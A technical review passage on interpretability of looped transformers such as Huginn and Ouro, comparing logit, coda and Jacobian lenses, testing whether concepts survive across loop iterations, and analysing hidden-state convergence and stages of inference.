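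Blayney and colleagues trained linear probes on the same test, and the results support the second reading. Across their models, the probes were generally most accurate in the middle layers of a block, while logit-lens accuracy rose towards the end. The two methods aren't fully comparable, because each probe received an average over all the tokens of a question and answer, but the result still suggests that poor logit-lens accuracy in the middle of a loop doesn't mean the model has lost the information.

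### Does training with the output head make states readable?

Wang and Reid attribute these results to how training uses the output head. If training applies the head to states from many depths, the model learns to make those states decodable. Ouro's training does this explicitly by computing a loss at the end of every loop. They propose that Huginn's training does it implicitly, because the number of iterations varied and the output path therefore had to work on states from many depths.

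If they are right, varying the number of iterations during training could be enough to make intermediate states readable, so a readable state doesn't prove that the developers used a loss at every iteration.

The account fits Ouro well, since training applied the head only at the loop ends and decoding works far better there than inside the loops. It is incomplete for Huginn, because the head never receives a core state directly. Training with varying numbers of iterations encourages the coda to handle the state after any iteration, which agrees with the coda-lens results at the eighth iteration. But the two coda layers could translate the state from coordinates quite different from those the head reads, so this training needn't make the state readable by the logit lens.

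The residual stream may close part of this gap. Because each coda layer only adds to it, a component that already favours the right token can carry through to the head. Training could then reward core states that are partly in the head's coordinates. The size of the loop may also matter. No state in Huginn's core is more than three layers from the end of an iteration, while a state in Ouro-2.6B can be 47 layers away. If readability fades gradually with this distance, it would stay fairly even in Huginn but drop to almost nothing between the ends of iterations in Ouro. The measurements on the released models don't test either possibility.

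Wang and Reid call their explanation plausible and note that the models also differ in training data, size and input injection. A controlled test would train the same small model in several ways: with a fixed number of iterations and a loss only at the end, with a random number of iterations, and with a loss at every iteration. Blayney and colleagues trained small models in the first way, with four iterations, to study how layers come to perform different functions. If the logit lens also worked after each of the first three iterations of such a model, pressure from the output head could not be the reason.

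### Opposite results for Huginn's last core layer

Lu and colleagues found that the logit lens works worst on Huginn's fourth core layer, but Wang and Reid report that the mean probability of the actual next token peaks at this layer within each iteration. Both groups used the released Huginn model with 16 iterations. Wang and Reid cite the earlier paper's finding that the two lenses disagree, but don't discuss why their ordering of the layers is the reverse.

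The two studies decoded different kinds of tokens. Lu and colleagues looked at one position per prompt, where Huginn has to answer a calculation that it usually gets wrong. Wang and Reid averaged over all positions in eight chats, where many of the next tokens are routine words such as "of" or "the". The findings could both be correct if the fourth core layer represents routine continuations in the coordinates of the output head and the results of arithmetic in some other way.

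Mean rank also depends mostly on the worst cases, while mean probability depends mostly on the best. If a layer gives the right token a probability of 0.5 at 5% of positions and ranks it 30,000th at the rest, its mean rank is about 28,500. Its mean probability is 0.025, which is within the range for Huginn's core. A second layer that always ranked the right token fifth, with a probability of 0.01, would have a far better mean rank but a worse mean probability.

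This can't be the whole explanation, though. Lu and colleagues also counted how many of the top five tokens were numbers, a measure that a few extreme ranks can't distort, and the fourth layer scored close to zero. The logit lens does fail on this layer at the position where the answer begins.

Normalisation could matter too. Lu and colleagues say they normalise each state before applying the output matrix. Wang and Reid write their readout only as unembed(h), so it is unclear whether they do the same. Dividing a state by its overall size changes the probabilities but not the order of the tokens. But a normalisation layer usually also multiplies each channel by a learned factor, which can change the order.

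Another possible explanation is an offset in the layer numbers, since Wang and Reid number the final coda state one lower than their own formula does. If all their recorded numbers were one too low, the layer they call the fourth core layer would be the first core layer of the next iteration, which Lu and colleagues found readable. But the mismatched number seems more likely to be a slip in the wording, because the positions Wang and Reid give for their lens targets follow the formula.

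The difference in token positions is the most promising of these explanations, and it is easy to test. Wang and Reid released their readouts for every layer and position, so a researcher could separate routine words from answers the model has to work out. Running both measures on the arithmetic questions would settle what role the metric plays. If the explanation holds up, the same four layers would have to leave some predictions in the head's coordinates and others outside them. The suggestion that the fourth layer serves two purposes doesn't explain this difference, since that suggestion applies equally to every token.

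### What a decoded token shows about use

At the end of each loop in Ouro, the logit lens gives the answer the model would output if it stopped there. Elsewhere, it shows only that the state has a component favouring a certain token. Later layers may build on this component, leave it unused or remove it.

Testing whether a model uses such a component requires changing it. Wang and Reid removed the direction associated with the answer token from the states of prompts that each model had answered correctly. Huginn then answered none of its 28 prompts correctly, Ouro 8 of 42 and Qwen3.6-27B 19 of 36. Removing the direction of an unrelated word changed no answers in any model. The answer directions therefore affect the output, most strongly in the two looped models, whose states are easier to decode directly. But these directions came from the Jacobian lens, so the experiment supports the logit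 lens only to the extent that the two lenses pick out similar directions.

A failed readout is weak evidence that information is missing from a state. In Huginn, the logit lens decoded one state as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens decoded the same state as digits. If Lu and colleagues had used only the logit lens on the fourth core layer, they might have concluded that the layer contained nothing about arithmetic.

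The coda lens can err in the other direction because the coda consists of two full transformer layers, which can do further computation and use attention to bring in information from earlier tokens. A number that appears after the coda may therefore have been only partly worked out in the state being studied. The logit lens adds no such computation, so any answer it finds was already in the state.

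Information that a lens decodes correctly may still not help the model. Wang and Reid gave Huginn passages of text and asked it to name the author, a task where the language of the passage is relevant. The name of the language was among the Jacobian lens's top five tokens in every case, compared with 62% when the language didn't matter for the task. But Huginn didn't name the right author in any of the eight cases.

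## Can a linear map carry a readout from one iteration to another?

The logit lens decodes almost nothing from Ouro's states between the ends of its loops. A Jacobian lens deals with this by first mapping a state linearly to a later state that the head can decode. In a looped model, that later state may belong to a different iteration, in which case the map must carry the content across the boundary between iterations. A researcher could also fit a map at one iteration and use it to decode states from the others. Wang and Reid found that maps carry content only a short way in Ouro and Huginn, but that maps fitted at different iterations are very similar.

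### Fitting a Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens comes from a 2026 paper by Wes Gurnee and colleagues on whether language models have a global workspace, a psychology term for a shared store of information that many mental processes can use. They found that the lens can decode concepts an ordinary transformer is using but hasn't written down, in a band of its middle layers. For example, Wang and Reid asked Qwen3.6-27B, their unlooped comparison model, to describe a big match without naming the sport. While Qwen was writing about a boot connecting with a sphere, the Jacobian lens at layer 42 gave "football" a probability of 0.54. The logit lens gave fragments such as an opening bracket, with probabilities of about 0.001.

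The fit needs only ordinary text, without labels. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, spell out the recipe. For each prompt, the software runs the model once and adds up the target layer's states over the token positions u:

Z = Σ h(target, u).

It then computes how Z changes with the source state at each position t, and averages over positions and prompts:

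J = E[∂Z / ∂h(source, t)].

A token can't affect earlier ones, so each derivative includes the source state's influence on its own position and all later ones. The recipe uses 1,000 Wikipedia prompts of 128 tokens each and excludes the first 16 positions and the last, leaving 111 per prompt. Wang and Reid used the same prompts for Ouro-2.6B, Huginn and Qwen.

One backward pass gives the derivatives of one coordinate of Z with respect to all source layers. As *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains, each prompt therefore needs one forward pass and as many backward passes as the state has coordinates. Ouro-2.6B's state has 2,048 coordinates, so 1,000 prompts require about 2 million backward passes per target, although software can run many of them together. Fitting all of Ouro's original lenses took Wang and Reid under three hours on Nvidia B200 GPUs.

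The tuned lens gets its maps by training. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) used about 66 million tokens for this. A looped model would need a trained map for every virtual layer. The Jacobian lens also has a separate matrix for each source layer, but one set of backward passes produces all of these matrices.

A failed readout is also more informative with a Jacobian map. The map describes only the average effect of the model's own later layers, so its failure to carry a concept is evidence about those layers.

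Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, had earlier trained the tuned lens on two kinds of recurrent network, Mamba and RWKV. It predicted text better than the logit lens at every layer. These networks repeat their computation from token to token, but each layer has its own weights and runs once per token, so one map per layer was still enough.

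It isn't obvious that an average derivative should decode anything. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, explain it by comparing J with W, the matrix that best predicts the target state from the source state in the least-squares sense. If f is the computation between them and the source states follow a normal distribution, the two matrices are equal:

E[∂f/∂h] = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹ = W.

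J differs from W because real states aren't exactly normally distributed, and even W leaves an error because f isn't linear. Yan and colleagues measured both errors in Qwen3-8B and found that they shrink as the source layer approaches the target. The error from nonlinearity can be severe. For example, if f(h) = h² and h is distributed symmetrically around zero, the source fully determines the target, but the average slope is zero, so the lens decodes nothing.

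### Why one lens for the whole model fails

Wang and Reid first treated each unrolled model as one long transformer and used its last virtual layer as the target of every map, as one would with an ordinary model. In Ouro, the resulting lens decoded punctuation throughout the first three loops. In Huginn, it worked only in about the last two iterations.

Distance is part of the reason, since it weakens the maps in all three models. Wang and Reid scale their measure of a map's size so that an identity matrix, which leaves every state unchanged, scores 1. Ouro's average map scores 1.24 when it starts one layer before the target, but between 0.13 and 0.3 when it spans more than a full loop. Over long distances, the same change in a source state pushes the target in different directions on different prompts, and these effects cancel in the average. Qwen's map over 39 layers scores only 0.46, and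 the top token it decodes matches the model's final choice in only 2% of cases.

That map is still useful because a few directions have a consistent effect across prompts and remain after the averaging. These can include the directions of nameable concepts. Wang and Reid therefore judge a lens by whether a particular concept ranks far above chance and whether editing the state along its direction changes what the model does, rather than by bulk statistics, which describe the state vector as a whole.

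They replaced the single lens with several, each with a nearer target. For Ouro, the targets are the ends of the four loops. These lenses made concepts that the single lens had missed readable from the second loop on. On the prompt about the unnamed sport, the lens for the third loop gave "football" a probability of 0.50 at layer 26, compared with 0.02 under the logit lens.

Loop ends are a natural target in Ouro because the model is trained so that the output head can decode them. The ends of iterations are harder to justify as targets in Huginn, because its output head can decode core states only weakly.

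### The Italy test

To find out whether the loop boundary matters apart from distance, Wang and Reid tested whether the maps preserved a concept. They used the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", which requires the model to identify Italy but never names it. They chose source and target states that both represented Italy, mapped the source state to the target, and checked whether "Italy" was still the top decoded token. They also checked whether the mapped state pointed more towards Italy than towards control words.

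| Map | Layers crossed | State cosine | Does Italy survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, middle layers to the target | 39 | 0.19 | yes |
| Ouro-2.6B, middle layers to the end of the same loop | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | yes |
| Ouro-2.6B, middle of loop 2 to middle of loop 3 | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | no |

The map across Ouro's boundary has a better state cosine than Qwen's map, which means it carries the vector as a whole more accurately, yet it loses the concept of Italy. The component for Italy falls to about a tenth of its value in the actual target state, no better than for control words, while the overall size of the state falls only to between 0.27 and 0.46. A researcher who relied on statistics for the whole vector would have chosen the wrong map.

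The result rests on a single prompt and concept. The comparison within Ouro also confounds crossing a loop boundary with distance, because the maps inside a loop span at most 23 layers and those across the boundary span at least 32. Success over 39 layers in Qwen suggests that distance alone isn't the cause, but Qwen is ten times larger and has a different architecture. Repeating the test with many concepts, and with maps of equal length inside and across Ouro's loops, would give a firmer answer.

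### Decoding and re-encoding in Ouro

Wang and Reid propose that Ouro changes how it represents content at each loop boundary. In their account, a loop's middle layers represent Italy in coordinates suited to computation, and its last layers decode the loop's conclusions into a form the output head can read, as training requires. The next loop then re-encodes this state into its own internal coordinates. This re-encoding is nonlinear and depends on the prompt, so the average derivative doesn't capture it. Blayney and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the fall in logit-lens accuracy at the start of each Ouro loop.

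Ouro may keep the information about Italy even though the map loses it. The prompt enters Ouro only once, so anything the third loop uses to represent Italy must come from the state at the end of the second. The third loop may recover the concept directly from that state, or work it out again from the words of the prompt, which the state also carries. The test can't distinguish these possibilities. It also doesn't rule out every linear map, because the average derivative equals the best linear predictor only under the conditions that Yan and colleagues describe. A stricter test would use regression to fit a map from the middle of one loop to the middle of the next.

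Wang and Reid attribute the loss of content to the supervised loop ends rather than to looping itself, and they cite Huginn as evidence. Huginn passes its state on without first preparing it for the output head, and concepts that appear by the third or fourth iteration stay readable through all 16. Wang and Reid argue that if repeating a block destroyed content, Huginn should lose it too.

But Huginn also receives the encoded prompt again at every iteration. When Wang and Reid stopped supplying it from the ninth iteration on, the median rank of the answer fell from 11 to 2,749 within one iteration, and then to about 40,000, roughly the level of chance. Huginn keeps a concept readable by rebuilding it from the prompt, so its behaviour doesn't show that an unsupervised boundary preserves content.

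The boundaries between loops also differ in normalisation. Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models*, counted calls to each model's normalisation modules. Ouro normalises its state at the end of every loop with the same module that prepares the output head's input, while Huginn uses the corresponding module once per forward pass. When the researchers removed this step between Ouro-2.6B's loops, its accuracy at evaluating logic circuits fell from 64% to zero at four loops. Using a linear probe, they found no sign of the answer in the resulting states.

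The normalisation doesn't necessarily destroy concepts. Viakhirev and colleagues found that small models trained without it did at least as well as models trained with it. They conclude that a model has to run with the same kind of loop it trained with. Ouro and Huginn differ in supervision, normalisation and input injection, and any of these could contribute to the loss of the concept of Italy. Wang and Reid call for controlled training runs that vary only the boundary.

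### Huginn's range of about two iterations

Each Huginn lens decodes reliably only during the one or two iterations before its target. Wang and Reid gave Huginn a prompt about the capital of the country known for sushi. The answer was present throughout, but each lens ranked "Tokyo" first only near its own target. The lens aimed at the end of iteration 4 did so in iterations 3 and 4, the lens for iteration 8 in iteration 8, the lens for iteration 12 in iterations 11 and 12, and the lens for the end of the coda in iterations 15 and 16.

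Two iterations of Huginn's core are eight layers, far fewer than the 39 that the concept survived in Qwen. The average map from a core state scores below 0.06 within four or five iterations, but the map from the second prelude layer scores between 0.54 and 0.77 for every target, however late. The prelude's output enters the core at each iteration, so it always has a short route to the target. Wang and Reid suggest that this repeated input is also why a core state's influence fades so quickly.

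Huginn's training for path independence may shorten the range further, because a loop whose result doesn't depend on its starting state must shrink differences between states. If each iteration halved such a difference, about 6% would remain after four. An early state would then have little influence even on a single prompt. The explanation for Ouro is different: early states have strong effects, but these cancel across prompts. Measuring the size of Huginn's derivatives on individual prompts would show whether shrinkage or cancellation matters more.

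Another experiment suggests that the range reflects Huginn's memory as well as the limits of the lens. Wang and Reid replaced the injected prompt with a different one partway through the run. The old answer faded within about two iterations, and the model's output followed the new prompt.

### Comparing maps from different iterations

A looped transformer can be viewed as a deep network that reuses its weights, or as one procedure that runs repeatedly. Wang and Reid tested both views by comparing fitted maps. They flattened each matrix into a vector and calculated the cosine between two vectors, which is 1 when the matrices are proportional.

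Which view fits depends on the map's target. In Ouro-2.6B, for example, a map from layer 30 to the final output spans 113 layers if it starts in the second loop and 65 if it starts in the third. A map from layer 30 to the end of the same loop spans 17 layers in both cases.

Maps to the final output from different executions of the same physical layer have a mean cosine of 0.676, compared with 0.711 for all pairs of layers, so sharing weights doesn't make the maps more alike. The slightly lower mean doesn't show that sharing makes them less alike, because similarity falls with distance and executions of the same layer are 80 virtual layers apart on average, compared with about 64 for all pairs. Similarity falls smoothly from 0.989 for neighbouring layers to 0.087 for layers 190 apart, with no bump at multiples of 48, the distances between executions of the same layer.

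The pattern reverses when each map leads to the end of its own iteration.

| Comparison of maps from different iterations | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn |
|---|---|---|
| Same distance from their targets | 0.885 | 0.9991 |
| Different distances from their targets | 0.716 | 0.43 (one iteration apart) |
| Random pairs | 0.555 | not given |

Within Ouro's middle layers, the cosine at equal distances is 0.932, and between the third and fourth loops it is 0.988. At a cosine of 0.885, rescaling one map to fit the other as closely as possible still leaves a difference of 47% of the map's size. At Huginn's 0.9991, the remaining difference is only 4%.

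Shared weights alone don't explain why Huginn's lenses are nearly identical across iterations, since a nonlinear block has different derivatives at different states. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (Olszowiec et al., 2026) reports that the states of nearly all tokens settle in Huginn, which may explain the rest. If a state reaches a fixed point, the block receives the same state at every later iteration, so its derivatives are the same too. If the state still moves slightly, the derivatives change slightly. Wang and Reid's figure of 0.9991 compares lenses aimed at the ends of iterations 8 and 12, when many states may already have settled. If this explanation is right, lenses for the first few iterations should agree less well.

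Wang and Reid conclude that a map fitted at one iteration of Huginn's loop can be used at all the others. The distance to the target has to be the same as when the map was fitted, because a mismatch of one iteration lowers the cosine to 0.43. In Ouro, a map fitted at one loop only approximates the map for another, and the substitution should work best between the later loops.

This is compatible with the Italy test. If the maps for loops 2 and 3 are similar, the two loops represent Italy along similar directions in their middle layers, and the map from loop 2 could decode a state from loop 3. The Italy test used a different map, which describes how changing a state in loop 2 affects the state in loop 3 on average. That effect can be weak even when both loops represent the concept in the same way. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that probes trained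 on the second or third loop work on the fourth without measurable loss, which also suggests that the loops share coordinates.

Matrix similarity is only indirect evidence that a map borrowed from another iteration will decode the right tokens. In their Mamba paper, Wang and Reid warn that a few coordinates can dominate a fitted Jacobian. Two matrices could therefore be similar overall but differ on the coordinates that identify a concept. To test the borrowed map directly, one could decode the same states with it and with the map fitted to those states, then compare the top tokens.

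### Multiplying maps together

A researcher might also hope to build a long map from short ones. On a single prompt the chain rule allows this. For a source v, an intermediate layer w and a target t,

J(v→t) = J(w→t) · J(v→w).

But a lens averages over prompts, and the average of a product can differ from the product of the averages. Suppose both factors are +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half. Their product is always +1, but each factor averages zero, so the product of their averages is zero.

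Wang and Reid compared directly fitted maps with products of two shorter maps that meet at a cut. In Ouro, with the cut at the end of the second or third loop, the cosine between the two was 0.94 to 1.00. In Qwen, with the cut at layer 24, it was 0.69 to 0.95. In Huginn, with cuts at the ends of iterations 8 and 12, it was 0.25 to 0.84 and was lowest for sources far from the cut. A researcher can therefore save memory in Ouro by fitting the loops separately and multiplying the resulting maps, but has to fit Huginn's long maps directly.

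Ouro's result shows only that the derivatives before and after a loop end hardly vary together from prompt to prompt. Wang and Reid take it as evidence that each loop gives the next a self-contained summary, but the complete state at Qwen's layer 24 also determines everything that follows. In Huginn, the derivatives vary together much more, and multiplying their averages discards this shared variation. For a source in Huginn's prelude, the product of averages would also omit every route by which the prompt enters again after the cut.

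Multiplying maps makes long ones easier to obtain but doesn't make them more readable. In Ouro, the product reproduces the direct map to the final output, and that map decoded only punctuation in the first three loops.

### What a Jacobian lens can miss

These findings come from one pretrained checkpoint per family, and the checkpoints differ in size, training data and architecture. Wang and Reid repeated the full analysis on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a version with further training on reasoning examples, and its maps could be multiplied almost as accurately. This shows that the results hold after additional training, but the model isn't an independent example of a carry loop. For Huginn, they examined only runs of 16 iterations.

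The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. It can identify "Italy", but not a plan, a relation between two people or a name that spans several tokens, because none of these has its own direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, also lists this limit for the logit lens and tuned lens. It adds that Jacobian readouts close to the output only show what the model is about to write.

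A third limit concerns content that a model holds but isn't using yet. Wang and Reid asked each model to bring to mind a concept that the text hadn't mentioned, then looked for it in the middle layers. In all three models, it ranked no higher than matched control concepts. They explain that the lens measures influence on the output, so it can't detect content that has no current effect on the next token. A null result therefore can't show whether the concept was absent or present but unused.

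Their description of this blind spot needs two qualifications. First, the derivatives include effects on later tokens, not just the next one, although Yan and colleagues found that nearby positions account for much of the total in Qwen3-8B. Second, J is an average over the Wikipedia prompts, so it doesn't change with what the model is currently doing. The lens could therefore still decode an idle concept if it lay along the same direction as when it is active. The lens would miss content stored outside the residual stream or along directions that rarely affect the output.

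Wang and Reid's work on Mamba shows that the second case can occur. Mamba carries a recurrent state from token to token alongside its residual stream. When the model read lists of words, earlier words remained readable in the recurrent state while their readability in the residual stream changed. A looped transformer's attention keys and values also lie outside the residual stream, so a lens on that stream doesn't decode them.

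## How do hidden states and the work of each layer change between iterations?

Huginn's lenses may agree so closely because its states have nearly stopped changing. If so, an explanation of what a layer does in one iteration would mostly apply to later iterations too, because the layer receives nearly the same state each time.

### Convergence and fixed points

In the simplest possible loop, the state is a single number:

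x(t+1) = ρ x(t) + b.

If ρ lies between 0 and 1, the state approaches the fixed point x* = b / (1 − ρ), and each iteration multiplies the remaining distance by ρ:

x(t) − x* = ρ^t (x(0) − x*).

At ρ = 0.52, about 4% of the initial distance remains after five iterations. At ρ = 1, each iteration only adds b, so two runs with different starting values stay the same distance apart, and there is no fixed point unless b is zero.

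A hidden state has thousands of coordinates, so a matrix A replaces ρ. Repeated multiplication by A shrinks every vector towards zero if A's spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. Blayney and colleagues measured a spectral radius of 0.52 for the linear part of the retrofitted OLMo-2 model's update. The real update also includes attention and MLPs, which can speed up convergence or prevent it, so the 4% is only an illustration.

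When a looped block has several layers, each layer's output has its own fixed point. Take a block of two layers, B₁(x) = 0.5x + 3 and B₂(x) = x − 2. A full pass computes 0.5x + 1, which has its fixed point at 2. Starting from 10, the layers produce

8, 6, 6, 4, 5, 3, 4.5, 2.5, ...

The outputs of B₁ (8, 6, 5, 4.5) approach 4, and those of B₂ (6, 4, 3, 2.5) approach 2. Each layer's output converges across iterations, but the state approaches a cycle (4, 2, 4, 2) when read in order of virtual depth.

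Blayney and colleagues prove that if a loop of any number of layers has a fixed point, the same loop started at any other layer has one too. With two layers, B₁ and B₂, suppose that B₂(B₁(x*)) = x*. Applying B₁ to both sides gives B₁(B₂(y*)) = y*, where y* = B₁(x*), so y* is a fixed point of the loop that starts at B₂.

They also prove that attention settles as the states settle. Between two iterations, a layer's attention pattern can change by at most a constant times the change in the state it receives. The constant depends on the layer's query and key matrices and on the size of its inputs, which normalisation limits. If the constant is large, attention can still change noticeably when the state changes only a little.

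### Which models converge, and why

Blayney and colleagues ran four models for 128 iterations on 256 GSM8K problems. For each layer, they measured the distance between the hidden state at each iteration and the hidden state at the last iteration. This distance fell quickly in Huginn, the retrofitted Llama and Parcae. In Ouro-1.4B, the hidden state kept drifting and did not reach a fixed point.

Ouro's individual steps became small, but small steps can still move the hidden state far if they point in similar directions. For example, steps of length 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit.

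To separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of training, the researchers built 12-layer models with random weights and varied the normalisation and the input injection. No version was stable without injection. Adding injection led to a fixed point with most kinds of normalisation, but Ouro's arrangement was still unstable. Ouro normalises the input and output of every attention and MLP step, and normalises the whole state again after each loop.

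One of the unstable versions looked stable under cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors. Its state grew at every iteration, so each update was small relative to the state and hardly changed its direction. A researcher who checks convergence with cosine similarity therefore also needs to check the length of the state.

Injection helps partly because it changes A, the matrix that carries the old state forward in Parcae's update. Without injection, the residual stream passes the old state on unchanged, so A is the identity matrix and its spectral radius is 1. With injection, a learned matrix combines the old state with the encoded prompt, and A is the part of that matrix that acts on the state. Blayney and colleagues show that common ways of initialising the learned matrix give A a spectral radius below 1 when the state is wide. Under Xavier initialisation, for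 example, the radius is about 0.82.

After training, the spectral radius is still below 1 in the retrofitted models, at 0.48 for Llama, 0.45 for TinyLlama and 0.52 for OLMo-2. Huginn's matrix has a radius of 0.24, but this linear analysis doesn't apply to Huginn, because it normalises its residual stream. The analysis doesn't apply to Ouro either. Even where it applies, a radius below 1 doesn't guarantee convergence, because the transformer layers also change the state.

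Injection also lets a re-read loop discard its starting state without losing the prompt, since that state is only noise. A carry loop's starting state contains the prompt, so reaching the same fixed point from every start would erase it. A carry loop can still converge, but different prompts have to lead to different fixed points.

In *Looping Beyond Twice*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a block of a mixture-of-experts model nine times without injection, and the variance of its activations exploded over the iterations. They stabilised the model by scaling down each layer's update and mixing the original embedding back in at each loop. Leaving out the embedding raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) from 18.62 to 26.05.

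Blayney and colleagues ran the most direct test of stability, using small models they trained with Parcae's design. They replaced the matrix A with a single number ρ and trained versions with values from 0.25 to 1. They used a random number of iterations in training, with a mean of 8 and a maximum of 16, then ran the models for up to 128. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing, and perplexity rose once the model ran for more iterations than in training. The stable models kept a consistent perplexity.

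Every version in this experiment received the encoded prompt at each iteration, so injection alone doesn't ensure stability. With ρ = 1, the loop keeps adding the prompt without reducing what it added before. The models had only about 140 million parameters, but the experiment, unlike comparisons between Huginn and Ouro, varied stability while keeping almost everything else the same.

### Orbits and steady drift

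A few of Huginn's states never reach a fixed point. Geiping and colleagues found states that orbit on prompts requiring numerical reasoning, and others that drift steadily in one direction. Blayney and colleagues call the drifting states "sliders" and counted both kinds across the whole GSM8K test set.

Researchers compared each token's state at 128 successive iterations with its final state. They counted a token as having reached a fixed point if the cosine similarity was at least 0.95 at 90% of the iterations. They then checked the remaining tokens for a regular oscillation or a steady trend.

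Without a system prompt, 0.02% of Huginn's tokens failed to reach a fixed point. Geiping and colleagues had plotted orbits using a long system prompt that describes Huginn as a careful, deliberate assistant. With that prompt, the share rose to 0.14%, and 2.8% of the problems contained at least one such token. Padding of the same length gave 0.05%, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. The retrofitted Llama had almost no such tokens.

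These percentages depend on the cut-offs, which Blayney and colleagues chose by eye. A cosine similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees, so a small orbit would count as a fixed point. If such small movements carry information, the count misses them.

In an example from Geiping and colleagues, the states after the block's intermediate layers also orbit. The state therefore cycles through the layers once per iteration, while each layer's output circles slowly over many iterations. Even on the prompt with the largest orbit, the layers' attention statistics stayed broadly the same.

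### Movement within a loop and between loops

A model can also contain several loops. In *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025) trained a 12-layer model of GPT-2's size in which layer 4, layers 5–6 and layer 7 formed three separate loops. Within a loop, the change in the hidden state at each step became much smaller over 5 to 10 iterations. The change from one loop to the next was much larger than the average step within a loop.

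Their ratio exaggerates this contrast somewhat. It divides the move between loops by the average step within the earlier loop, so running that loop for longer adds more small steps, which lowers the average and raises the ratio. Each loop also receives fresh random noise, which may contribute to the move between loops.

Pappone and colleagues describe successive steps as increasingly orthogonal, meaning closer to right angles. In the later checkpoints, the cosine between them settled at about 0.5 to 0.65, or an angle of roughly 50 to 60 degrees. The path bends, but each step still goes partly in the direction of the previous one.

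Their model moves from one loop to another without returning, whereas Huginn and Ouro return to the same layers. The two studies are still consistent, because repeatedly applying the same weights changes a converging state less and less, while switching to different weights can change it a lot. Both effects occur within a single loop in Huginn, where the state keeps moving between the fixed points of different layers long after each layer's output has stopped changing from one iteration to the next.

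### Why more of Ouro's tokens settle under a looser test

Olszowiec and colleagues report that most tokens settle in Ouro-2.6B, which seems to conflict with the drift in Ouro-1.4B. The results differ partly because the models differ and partly because they define settling by the size of the steps, not by the distance to a fixed point. They divide a run into thirds and count a token as settled if its average step in the last third is less than a quarter of its average step in the first.

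The strictness of this test depends on how many iterations a model runs. Six iterations of Ouro contain five steps between successive states, so the test compares the fifth step with the first. Huginn's 16 iterations contain 15 steps, and the test compares the last five with the first five. If steps shrink by a constant factor per iteration, Ouro passes only if that factor is below 0.71, while Huginn passes if it is below 0.87. The last column of the table gives this limit for each model.

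| Model | Iterations | Tokens that settled | Largest shrink factor that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 6 | 10–19% | 0.71 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 6 | 40–62% | 0.71 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 6 | 93–96% | 0.71 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 6 | 86–92% | 0.71 |
| LoopUS-1.7B | 20 | 100% | 0.90 |
| Parcae-1.3B | 8 | 100% | 0.76 |
| Huginn-0125 | 16 | 98–99% | 0.87 |
| Retrofitted OLMo-2 | 16 | 100% | 0.87 |

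The ranges cover competition math problems, simple arithmetic, and a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. For most models the choice of a quarter makes little difference. The last steps in Ouro-1.4B are about half as long as the first ones, while in six of the other models they are 3–15% as long. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking falls in between, at 28–30%.

Both studies therefore find that the hidden state of Ouro-1.4B keeps changing. The result for Ouro-2.6B doesn't show that it has a fixed point. Steps of length 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 would pass the test, since the last is a fifth of the first, but a state that continued this way might never converge. Ouro was trained with only four iterations, so its fifth step lies outside the trained range.

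Ouro-2.6B may settle more than Ouro-1.4B because each of its loops contains twice as many layers. If the steps in Ouro-1.4B halve over some number of loops, a model that does the work of two such loops in one would cut them to a quarter over the same number. The steps in Ouro-2.6B shrink by more than that, so the extra layers can explain only part of the difference.

LoopUS is a carry loop, and all its tokens settle. Its gate mixes the block's output with the previous state, so the state can change very little even when the block's output is far from it. A settled state therefore needn't be a fixed point of the block itself.

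Hidden states take about as long to settle on hard problems as on easy ones. In every model, the share of tokens whose states had settled differed by less than 3 percentage points between the easiest and hardest of five levels of math problems. The top predicted token usually stops changing before the state does.

### Stages of inference

In ordinary transformers, layers at different depths tend to do different kinds of work, which Lad and colleagues (2025) called stages of inference. Blayney and colleagues use a version with three stages. In the mixing stage, attention combines information from many tokens. In the embedding stage, around the middle of the network, the hidden states are most useful for classifying the text. In the refinement stage, the last layers sharpen the prediction of the next token.

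They track the first stage with the mixing score. If A(i,j) is the attention that token i pays to token j, the score of a text with n tokens is

M = 1/(n − 1) · Σ H(i) / log i, with H(i) = −Σ A(i,j) log A(i,j).

The outer sum runs over the tokens from the second to the last, and the inner one over the tokens that token i can attend to. Dividing by log i, the largest possible value of H(i), puts tokens early and late in the text on the same scale. A token that can attend to four tokens scores 1 if it spreads its attention evenly over them, and 0.12 if it gives 97% to one and 1% to each of the others.

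Blayney and colleagues found that most looped models repeat the three stages in each iteration, rather than spreading them over the whole run with mixing in the early iterations and refinement in the late ones. They compared each iteration's profile of mixing scores with that of an ordinary model. If the looped model had a prelude and coda, they included those in the comparison.

| Looped model | Ordinary model for comparison | Mean correlation |
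|---|---|---|
| Retrofitted Llama | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.89 |
| Parcae-770M | Parcae trained with one iteration | 0.81 |
| Ouro-1.4B | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.47 |
| Huginn-0125 | Llama 3.2 1B | −0.24 |

The high correlation shows that training the middle layers to repeat left their attention behaviour largely intact. It is unsurprising, though, because the retrofitted Llama was built from the model it is compared with, and 8 of the 14 layers in each profile are prelude and coda layers, which run only once.

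Parcae and Ouro are more informative because they were trained as looped models from the start. However, Ouro's correlation is only moderate, at 0.64 in the first loop and an average of about 0.41 across the other three. The claim that each of Ouro's loops mirrors an ordinary model holds for the general shape of the profile but not for its details.

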